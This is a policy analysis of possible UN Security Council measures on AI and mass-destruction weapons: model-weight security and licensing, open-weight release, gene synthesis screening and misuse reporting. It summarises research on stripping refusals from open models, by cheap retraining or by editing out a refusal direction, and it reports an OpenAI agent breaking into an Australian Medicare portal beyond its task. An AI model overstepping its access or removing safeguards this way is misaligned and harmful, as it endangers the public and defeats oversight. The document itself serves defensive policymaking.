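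The chip rule would do little against a small group of terrorists. Its limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (the bureau's measure of computing power), or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a typical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, those chips would need more than ten years to train a model at the old 10²⁶-operation threshold. The limit may slow a company that wants to build an advanced model, but a terrorist needs only a few chips for a short time to alter an existing one.

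The new rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Congress has considered a bill that would clearly extend the law to remote access but has not passed it. A Council resolution would raise the same question in every country whose export law is about shipping things. If the Council wanted states to control remote access to models, it would have to say so rather than rely on the word "export".

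### Whether weights are "related materials"

Under Resolution 1540, technology counts as related materials only if a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list covers it. Model weights could probably count as technology. The United States classified them that way in 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security linked advanced models to weapons development in its explanation. It is harder to determine whether the weights are on a qualifying list.

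The resolution does not specify which state's national list counts. If any state's list were enough, the American entry would have given all 193 UN members a duty to control weights in January 2025, and the bureau alone would have ended that duty in November 2026. Few governments would accept that one country could change their obligations like this. The definition reads more naturally as referring to each state's own list. On that reading, the United States may have had a duty under Resolution 1540 to control the listed weights while it was declining to enforce the entry. It could have answered that such a control was not "appropriate", and the vague wording would have made that answer hard to refute.

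Treaties and export control groups offer another route, though a narrow one. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items, covers technology needed to make or use some of the items on its lists. A model specially trained to explain how to make a listed nerve agent might be covered, but a general-purpose model that can explain the same chemistry probably would not be. The group also exempts information in the public domain, so publishing the weights would exempt even the specialised model. No export control group appears to list AI model weights themselves.

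Now that the American entry is gone, most weights are probably not "related materials" in any country. If one state listed them and its neighbour did not, the first would have to license exports and keep the files secure, while the neighbour could let a company sell copies to any buyer it did not know to be dangerous. A developer that disliked the controls could train its next model across the border. The definition of related materials also gives governments a reason not to list weights, because listing creates duties under Resolution 1540 that they would not otherwise have.

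The Council could solve this by describing the weights in the new resolution itself, as it did with the items it banned from sale to North Korea and Iran. Every state would then have the same duty, whatever its own list contained.

### Protection from thieves and control of buyers

Security and licensing are different duties, though drafters may be tempted to put them into one paragraph on "controlling" weights. The American rule combined them by making good security a condition for using a licence exception. Each duty misses cases that the other covers. Export licensing doesn't stop thieves, because they don't apply for licences, and if an employee gives a stolen copy to a friend in the same city, the file never crosses a border. But a developer with excellent security can still sell a copy to a front company for a terrorist group, and only a licensing officer or the developer's own checks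 would stop the sale.

A security duty needs a measure of how much protection is enough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), written for the American research organisation RAND, proposed five levels, each describing the attackers that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
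| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Level 3 is the natural minimum for a resolution about non-State actors, since few terrorist groups could assemble more than ten skilled hackers and a million dollars. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice promise to plan for almost the same attacker. Levels 4 and 5 are about spies, but they still matter somewhat because a state that steals a model might have it stolen again or pass it to a group it supports. The RAND report judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would need help from governments, so the Council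 could not reasonably demand it from every company.

Companies' public claims mostly fall around the middle of this scale, and no leading developer appears to claim level 5. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 measures and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It said these should protect against sophisticated non-State attackers, but it excluded the most capable States and some sophisticated insiders from that claim. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale and recommended only level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

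Outsiders have little way to check any of this, because a company has good reason not to publish its defences in detail and a successful theft might go unnoticed. The yearly outside assessment in the American rule is a better example to follow than a company's own statement. Only the holders of covered models would have to pay for it, and large cloud companies already go through similar assessments to sell to the US government.

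### Why open release is different

Neither security measures nor licensing stops a developer from deliberately publishing its weights. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a company with a closed model can fix a similar problem the same day it is discovered.

Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model is cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 until it stopped refusing harmful requests, and the model kept its other abilities. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no retraining. In the 13 open-weight models studied, refusal depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. After the researchers edited the weights to erase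 that pattern, the models answered requests they had previously refused.

A safeguard is harder to remove if the model never learned the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. The models still knew little about the subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering is probably the most promising safeguard for open models. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a question, and much larger models may infer some of the missing material from the other biology they learn.

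Developers can at least test for the worst case before they publish a model's weights, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI then released the original gpt-oss models.

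Comparing a new model only with those already available is reasonable for a single release. But if every developer does this, each new model can look acceptable while the help available to a terrorist keeps growing. A resolution should therefore base its standard for open models on what their altered copies can do, rather than on how much those copies add to what existing models can do.

### How long a control would last

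Open models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks only.

A control that leaves open release alone can keep a given ability scarce only until an open model catches up. The useful time is

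$$\text{time protected} = \text{lag} - \text{delay before the control takes effect}.$$

Suppose a closed model becomes able to give serious help with a weapon on 1 January. If open models lag by four months, one could do the same by about 1 May. A government that needs two months to test the closed model and place it under control would then have about two months before an open model matches it. A government that needs six months would have no time left, and a seven-month lag would leave it only one month.

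The American rule would have done badly on this measure. The bureau published it on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. With today's four-month lag, open models would have matched January's best closed models by the day the rule began to apply. Most of the security conditions were not due until a year after publication. A licence to export weights would normally have lasted four years, or twelve times the lag.

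Such a control would still have some value because it would apply to each new model, so it would always cover the newest few months of progress. During those months, the developer could watch for misuse, and the authorities could warn DNA synthesis companies about what the next open models might be able to design. But this is a modest benefit for a worldwide licensing system, and vaccines or new detection equipment usually take much longer than four months to prepare.

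Neither estimate of the lag measures how much models help with biological weapons, so the lag is also an uncertain guide to that risk. An open model could match a closed one at coding and general reasoning but know less about viruses because its developer filtered the training data. An open model trained mainly on biology could trail at coding and general reasoning but know more about viruses.

The lag is short partly because companies choose to publish their weights. If every state stopped its developers from releasing dangerous weights, there might be no open copy after four months. The control would last until someone leaked a model or trained one beyond any government's reach, and nobody knows how long that would take. The four-month figure is therefore a strong argument against an American-style rule that exempts open weights, but a much weaker one against a rule that covers them.

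### The dispute over open weights

The main argument for restricting open release is that a government can reverse its decision to delay a harmless model but cannot recall a dangerous one after publication. A published model can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to laboratory software, so a test on the day of release may miss these later risks.

Researchers have strong reasons to object. Arditi and colleagues needed the weights to find out how refusal works, and their result helps developers build better safeguards but also helps people remove them. Scientists outside the big companies need weights to check what a model has learned and to repeat each other's experiments. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, so a result from last year may be impossible to reproduce. Vetted researchers could do some of this work under supervision,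 using weights on a secure computer. But somebody would have to choose the researchers, and scientists in countries with few contacts at the large companies would probably wait longest for access.

Strict rules on open weights could reduce competition by letting a few companies decide who may use the most capable systems and at what price. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face made a version of this argument to the Council in September. A large company might also support such rules because they would hurt its rivals. These concerns are a good reason to keep the rule narrow but not to abandon it, since most open models do not help weapon-makers and would remain unrestricted.

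Open weights can give poorer states independence. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad, and a local company can adapt it to a language that foreign developers ignore. Nobody can cut off the country's access in a political dispute. The benefit is smaller for the largest models, because running a model with a trillion weights requires hardware that many universities cannot afford. Smaller models bring most of the practical gains, and a well-drawn definition would exclude nearly all of them from the limits. Some governments would still see any limit as a breach of their treaty rights to scientific cooperation.

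A ban limited to models that have failed a serious test also has a better chance of being adopted than one based on size. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a general ban would risk a Chinese veto. The United States exempted open weights even in its strictest rule. But neither government has an obvious interest in letting terrorists download a working guide to a biological weapon.

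Theft protection should be the easiest part to agree on. Companies already want to keep their closed weights from being stolen, and states with no models to protect would lose nothing under a security duty. A licensing duty should be light, without a list of trusted countries, because in this resolution it is meant to stop private weapon-makers, not to keep technology from governments.

The paragraph below is an illustration and comes from no existing draft. It treats theft, transfer and publication separately, and again leaves the definition of a covered model to another paragraph:

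> *Decides* that all States shall: (a) require anyone in their territory who holds unpublished weights of a covered model to protect them against theft by insiders and by well-funded criminal groups, and to have an independent assessor check that protection every year; (b) require authorization before anyone transfers a copy of such weights to another person abroad, and refuse it where there are reasonable grounds to believe that a non-State actor would use the copy to make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon; and (c) require anyone who intends to publish the weights of a covered model to test it first with its safeguards removed and after further training for harmful use, and prohibit publication if the altered model could significantly help a non-State actor to make or use such a weapon; and *decides* that giving a person access to a model without a copy of its weights is not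 a transfer under this paragraph;

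## Gene synthesis screening rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Controls on model weights can lose their value within months, once someone publishes an equally capable open model. Checks on DNA orders should stay useful longer because anyone with a design for a dangerous virus, made with or without AI, will usually still have to buy the DNA from a company.

### Why synthesis is a control point

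After scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private companies began to guard against misuse, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2006, a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. That year, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the government focus on the point where a company turns a digital order into DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

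More than 700 companies worldwide are known to sell synthetic DNA or RNA, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). That is a lot of companies to inspect, but far fewer than the laboratories that buy from them. Each company must know the sequence to make it, so it always has a chance to screen it first.

Gene synthesis screening does almost nothing about nuclear or chemical weapons, apart from toxins that living cells can make. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Some laboratories also now own benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site, so they may not need to order it.

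Resolution 1540 already requires states to control exports of "related materials", which probably include genetic material from certain pathogens because it is on the Australia Group's control lists. Companies need to screen their orders to comply with export controls in more than 50 countries, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, and in most places these laws are the main means of enforcement. But a company breaks them only if it ships dangerous material abroad without a licence, so they don't cover domestic sales.

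### How a company screens an order

Suppose a university laboratory in Lisbon orders a gene of 1,200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. The supplier first checks the customer. At a minimum, it can confirm that the email address belongs to the university, that the person works there and that the delivery address is genuine.

Screening software compares each order with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks short overlapping segments as well as the whole order, because a dangerous sequence may make up only a small part of it. Under the American framework of 2024, these segments were initially 200 nucleotides long, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Companies could choose their own software and exempt sequences that matched the database but posed no known risk.

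A match can come from a legitimate order, because harmless microbes share many genes with harmful relatives and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pieces of a virus. A human reviewer therefore looks at what the sequence does and asks about the customer, the institution and the intended use, as Gammack, an executive at a DNA synthesis company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The reviewer might ask the Lisbon laboratory for its biosafety approval or call the university's biosafety officer.

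The company then makes the gene or refuses the order, and keeps a record either way so that investigators can later find out who received what. If the order looks suspicious, the company should also tell the authorities, since it has no power to investigate a customer's intentions.

### The American policy

The US health department issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the 2010 guidance was the first from any national government. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Funded laboratories would have to buy their DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed a new screening framework.

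*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From April 2025, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50. Suppliers would then also have to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity but do not come from a listed organism, and for short orders that could be joined into something dangerous.

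The second stage did not go as planned. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline by 15 months. Eleven days before the October start date, the government had still not issued the guidance that companies needed in order to comply, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main rules. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers and check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report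 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers previously largely vouched for themselves, but under the new policy NIST will test them by trying to get dangerous orders past them. NIST will also maintain a common list of sequences of concern.

New benchtop synthesizers must not run a job unless a verified screening service has approved it, apart from limited offline use. Gronvall worries about the many machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or replace them.

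The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The threat of losing funding gives universities a strong incentive to comply, but it doesn't affect someone who never applies for grants. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The 2025 order had aimed to extend screening to that research, but NSTM-6 only encourages suppliers to treat all orders alike.

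Congress could close this gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the requirement would apply to every supplier selling to American customers and include audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

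A resolution that covered every supplier would therefore require more than current US policy does, and the United States would probably need a statute to comply. This need not lead to a veto, because the bills have sponsors from both parties and NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. No comparable group of AI companies has asked for binding limits on model weights.

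### The European proposal and the British guidance

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed on 16 December, would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever funds the customer's research. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit these businesses based on risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of annual worldwide revenue. Companies would also have to report suspicious transactions. An advisory group would monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

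The EU rules are still a proposal, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. In June 2026, member state governments agreed their position on a companion directive, which covers genetically modified microbes and organ processing (National Law Review, *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology*, 2026). The screening rules are in the main regulation, which governments and the European Parliament have to agree on separately.

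The United Kingdom published its screening guidance on 8 October 2024. It covers checks on customers and sequences, how to handle doubtful orders, and benchtop synthesis machines. The guidance sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and Zakaria and colleagues still described compliance as voluntary in June 2026.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | NSTM-6, November 2026 | Biotech Act proposal, December 2025 | Screening guidance, October 2024 |
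| Legal force | Condition of federal funding | Binding law, if adopted | Voluntary |
| Scope | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | All businesses making or selling in the EU | Suppliers and users |
| Checks | Customers, and every order of 50 nucleotides or more | Mandatory screening and reports of suspicious transactions | Customers and sequences |
| Benchtop machines | New machines must refuse unapproved jobs | Must have screening built in | Covered by the guidance |
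| Penalties | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue | None |

Regulators and companies also use different minimum sequence lengths for screening and different lists of dangerous sequences, so one company may refuse an order that another accepts. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could try several companies until one failed to flag the sequence. A resolution that required all states to mandate "screening" without setting a minimum standard would not solve this problem.

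The EU model is the better one for the Security Council to copy because a duty on sellers covers all of their customers. A funding condition works in the United States because the government pays for so much research, but a country that funds little science would have little to withhold. It would also fail to cover terrorist groups, the main targets of a resolution, because they are unlikely to receive government grants.

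New Zealand's government put mandatory screening into a wider gene technology bill, which stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms. A screening paragraph in an AI resolution could stall in the same way if permanent members of the Security Council opposed the paragraphs on developers or model weights. The Council could avoid this political risk by adopting the screening paragraph separately, since it does not need to mention AI.

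### China and the international standard

China is the largest market without national guidance on screening, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Its Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers of certain listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases, and bars individuals from owning them, but this is different from requiring DNA companies to check each order. Two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. A binding duty would therefore add relatively little burden for those two, and would require the same screening of Chinese competitors that have made no such promise. It is unclear whether this would persuade China to vote for the duty.

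The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. It is the first globally negotiated standard for screening synthetic DNA orders, and governments and companies can use it as a common text. States don't have to adopt it, but the Security Council could require them to by naming it in a resolution.

ISO 20688-2 would not be enough by itself, because it deals with longer gene fragments, genes and genomes. A companion standard covers pieces up to about 250 nucleotides, but it deals with production and quality control. A state that required only ISO 20688-2 might therefore leave unchecked many orders between 50 and 250 nucleotides that the American policy would cover. Drafters who want the 50-nucleotide limit should write it into the resolution.

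### How much of the market screens, and how well

Only 69 of the 700 or more known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to a map by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that promotes screening. The figure may understate how much screening happens, because some companies may screen without announcing it and because it gives small companies the same weight as large ones, which commonly screen. IBBIS also interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the companies they used.

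The United States accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of worldwide gene synthesis purchases. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep their American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, although they could screen only their American orders. The rules are much less likely to affect a small company that sells only within its own region.

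Screening systems can fail. In one test, researchers posed as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory and ordered fragments of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Together, the fragments would have been enough to reconstruct the virus. The consortium disputed the test, but the results are strong evidence against relying on suppliers' own promises, since a basic check on the customer should have raised doubts. The test did not show that an amateur could turn the fragments into a working virus, which takes considerable skill.

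In 2025, researchers found that screening software missed some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. Updates closed most of those gaps, so a resolution should require suppliers to keep their software current and have it retested after updates.

Public evidence on false alarms is poor. A simple example shows why even a small error rate matters. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software flags that order along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Then

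$$\text{share of flagged orders that are malicious} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.01 \times 99{,}999} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Reviewers would have to clear about 1,000 innocent customers to find one dangerous one. At half an hour each, that would take 500 hours, which a company of this size can manage. But after several hundred false alarms, a reviewer may start approving orders without much thought. Better lists and more exempted sequences would reduce both this risk and the workload.

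Lowering the minimum length from 200 to 50 nucleotides probably raises the number of alarms, since harmless organisms share more short stretches than long ones with dangerous organisms. A lower minimum still seems worthwhile for a resolution, but the extra work it creates will depend heavily on the quality of the list used for screening.

Gammack says screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally leads to a lost sale, but he gives no amounts. Zakaria and colleagues cite analyses for the UK and the EU in which the expected cost of doing nothing substantially exceeds the cost of screening. These estimates depend on the chance of a man-made epidemic, which nobody knows well. But the case for screening doesn't depend on a very precise estimate, because an epidemic could cost vastly more than a few hours of review.

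Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want it to be hard for a criminal to tell from public information which suppliers would accept his order. Reports on compliance under a resolution should not make this easier. A government could, for example, tell the 1540 Committee how many of its suppliers failed a test without publishing their names.

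### Unscreened sellers, split orders and researchers' time

If one country requires screening, customers can avoid it by buying from a country that doesn't. Some may have no criminal purpose and simply want the lower prices and faster delivery that a company can offer by skipping the checks. Gammack, who has a commercial interest in the issue, complains that responsible suppliers lose business this way. Mehta and Hopkins warn that new rules could favour large companies, which can comply more easily. Still, the movement of customers to countries without screening is a good argument for a binding resolution, which would apply in every country.

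Under a binding resolution, some suppliers would still not screen orders, because some governments would be slow to legislate and others would not inspect anyone. But there would be fewer such suppliers, and buyers' own governments could forbid purchases from them.

Split orders are harder to detect. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that someone could order short pieces from different companies and join them later. Each company would see only its own part and might have no reason to be suspicious. Work on comparing orders with each other is at an early stage, according to Zakaria and colleagues.

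Companies could share information about orders, but customers' sequences are often trade secrets, and few American companies would want to send them to a database that Chinese competitors could read. A national authority could instead collect some of this information. Under the new American policy, verified screening services will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so an official might notice that two companies had flagged the same customer. That won't help if neither company flags anything. Customer checks are the best remaining protection, because a person with no laboratory and no credible purpose looks suspicious even if he splits his order between companies.

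Screening also burdens researchers. A delayed gene order can hold up an experiment for weeks, and Esvelt expects the American policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Scientists at unfamiliar institutions, especially in poor countries, would probably face the most questions. A state can reduce this burden without weakening checks on unknown customers by verifying each institution once, so that its staff don't have to prove who they are with every order, and by setting a time limit for reviews.

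Zakaria and colleagues also warn that if rules require the methods of the best-equipped companies too soon, suppliers in poorer countries may give up on screening altogether. IBBIS offers its Common Mechanism, a shared screening tool, partly for companies without biosecurity experts. A resolution could start with basic checks and leave more advanced methods to standards that change over time.

### What host and importing states would do

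A state that hosts gene synthesis suppliers would need to know who they are, require them to screen, and have someone test whether they do. The duty must cover domestic sales as well as exports, because export controls already apply to some exports but not to sales at home. It should also cover resellers, or a customer could avoid screening by buying from a reseller that a careful supplier trusted. If the national authority lacks specialists, it could accept tests by a foreign regulator or an independent laboratory.

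A state with no gene synthesis suppliers can tell laboratories in its territory to buy only from suppliers that screen, although it cannot inspect companies abroad and its customs officers cannot identify the contents of a tube of clear liquid. It can also help foreign suppliers with their hardest task, deciding whether an unfamiliar customer is genuine. A supplier in Germany may know nothing about a clinic in Malawi, but an official in Lilongwe could confirm within a day that the clinic exists and that the person placing the order works there. Even a small ministry could maintain the contact point and list of laboratories this requires.

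The restriction on buyers should start later than the duty on suppliers. Otherwise, laboratories in countries whose usual suppliers don't screen might lose access to DNA before those suppliers have time to comply. Both kinds of state should also register benchtop machines already in use, because rules for new machines will not affect the old ones for years.

The following text is an illustration, not part of any existing draft. A state with no suppliers would mainly have to carry out parts (c) and (d). Reports of suspicious orders would need their own paragraph, as would the procedure for updating the list:

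> *Decides* that all States shall: (a) within twelve months, require anyone in their territory who makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA for customers at home or abroad to verify each customer, to compare every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a recognized and current list of sequences of concern, to have a qualified person review each match, to refuse the order unless the customer shows a legitimate purpose, and to keep records for at least eight years; (b) within the same period, require sellers of benchtop synthesizers to verify each buyer and to ensure that new machines refuse any job that has not passed equivalent screening, and register machines already in use; (c) within twenty-four months, require laboratories and other buyers in their territory to obtain synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that meet the requirements in (a); and (d) designate an authority to arrange independent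 tests of any suppliers in their territory and to help suppliers abroad verify customers there; and shall impose effective penalties on those who breach these requirements;

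## Reporting misuse incidents and attempts to national authorities

When a DNA company refuses a suspicious order or an AI developer closes a suspicious account, the person can try another company, perhaps in another country, unless someone warns the authorities. Several speakers at the Security Council in September wanted shared incident reporting. A breach of an Australian government website that summer shows how slowly a warning can cross a border without it.

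### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

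OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the problem on 15 September. They took the portal offline that evening and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

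OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to warn anyone in Australia, and the warning took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Nobody was trying to make a weapon, but the same delay in reporting a man in Sydney who seemed to be producing a toxin would have given him more than a month to continue after the company noticed him.

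Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. A legal deadline for companies would have shortened only the 29 days. The 54 days depended on how closely OpenAI watched its agents, and the last nine days depended on where the email arrived and who was on duty.

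### The deadlines in existing law

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury;
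- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach hurt nobody, and the released documents do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI, so SB 53 probably required no report. Any report would have gone to California officials. The law lets them pass reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

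After becoming aware that its model was involved in an incident, a company that has signed the EU Code of Practice must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. It must send the report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

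From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, that period began once a company had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. When Governor Hochul's office announced the amendments, it described the period as starting when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company could take weeks to determine that. The 2025 version also covered a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm, which might have included the Medicare breach. The amended law largely borrows California's narrower definition.

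| Rule | Time allowed | Who is told | Did the Medicare breach qualify? | Deadline if it had, counting from 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not | 27 August |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Uncertain | 17 August |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | An office in New York's financial regulator | No, because it was not yet in force, and probably not under its definition | 15 August |

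It is uncertain whether the EU rule applied, because the breach may not have been "serious", it happened outside the EU, and the agent was internal. Even under the longest of these deadlines, a report would have been due two weeks before OpenAI's email. But none of the three rules requires a company to warn the country where the incident happened.

OpenAI has also set its own deadlines. An Australian official, quoting news reports in September, wrote that the company would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. These deadlines are short, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

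All three rules have a more basic gap for weapons misuse, because they mostly cover harm that has already happened. If a developer found a user trying to make a nerve agent and closed his account before anyone died, it would probably not have to report him under any of them. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to report even the theft of a dangerous model's weights until someone gets hurt.

The EU's rules on chemicals for homemade explosives are a better precedent. A 2019 regulation requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, within 24 hours of judging them suspicious. They must report even if no attack has occurred and they have no proof that the customer is building a bomb. Each member state must have a contact point available at all hours.

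### What counts as an attempt

A man who asks a chatbot how ricin, a plant toxin, kills people may have just watched a crime drama. Even if the chatbot declines to give details, a question like this should never lead to a report by itself.

Over the next week the user asks thirty more times, claiming to be a novelist, then a doctor, then a police officer. Repeated probing is a good reason for the developer's staff to read the conversations, but it is weak evidence of a plan, since people who enjoy defeating safeguards and researchers who test them behave the same way. If the developer closes his account, it has decided that he broke its terms of service, which may ban far more than the law does. A duty to report every closed account would therefore let companies decide, through their terms, whose names go to the police.

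The case changes if the user has already complained at length about a colleague he wants dead, then uploads a photograph of an extract he has made and asks why it is so weak. The developer now has signs that he wants a weapon and is acting on it. Together, these should count as a reportable attempt, which a resolution could define as *conduct that gives reasonable grounds to believe that a person is trying to make, acquire or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or to help someone else do so*. If he poisons the colleague, the developer must report that too, but by then the report can only help investigators and doctors.

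This definition covers earlier conduct than the crime of attempt, which in American law requires a substantial step. The lower standard is reasonable because a report only starts an inquiry, and a company's staff can't be expected to decide whether buying a bag of seeds is a substantial step.

The definition leaves out "imminent" on purpose. In June 2025, OpenAI closed a Canadian user's account after finding violent content. It considered telling the police but decided there was no credible and imminent plan. The following February, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An imminence test would suit biological weapons even less, because they may take months of work before anyone is in immediate danger.

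DNA synthesis companies need the same duty to report. A person who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with the model's developer, so his DNA order may be the first step that any company can see. The synthesis company should report the order if its reviewer finds reasonable grounds for suspicion, and not merely because screening software flagged it.

### How the volume changes

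OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them concern weapons. If one prompt in a million led to a refusal for that reason, a duty to report every refusal would produce

$$2.5 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 2{,}500 \text{ reports a day}$$

from one product. At half an hour each, they would occupy more than 150 full-time officials. Nearly all of the people in them would be harmless.

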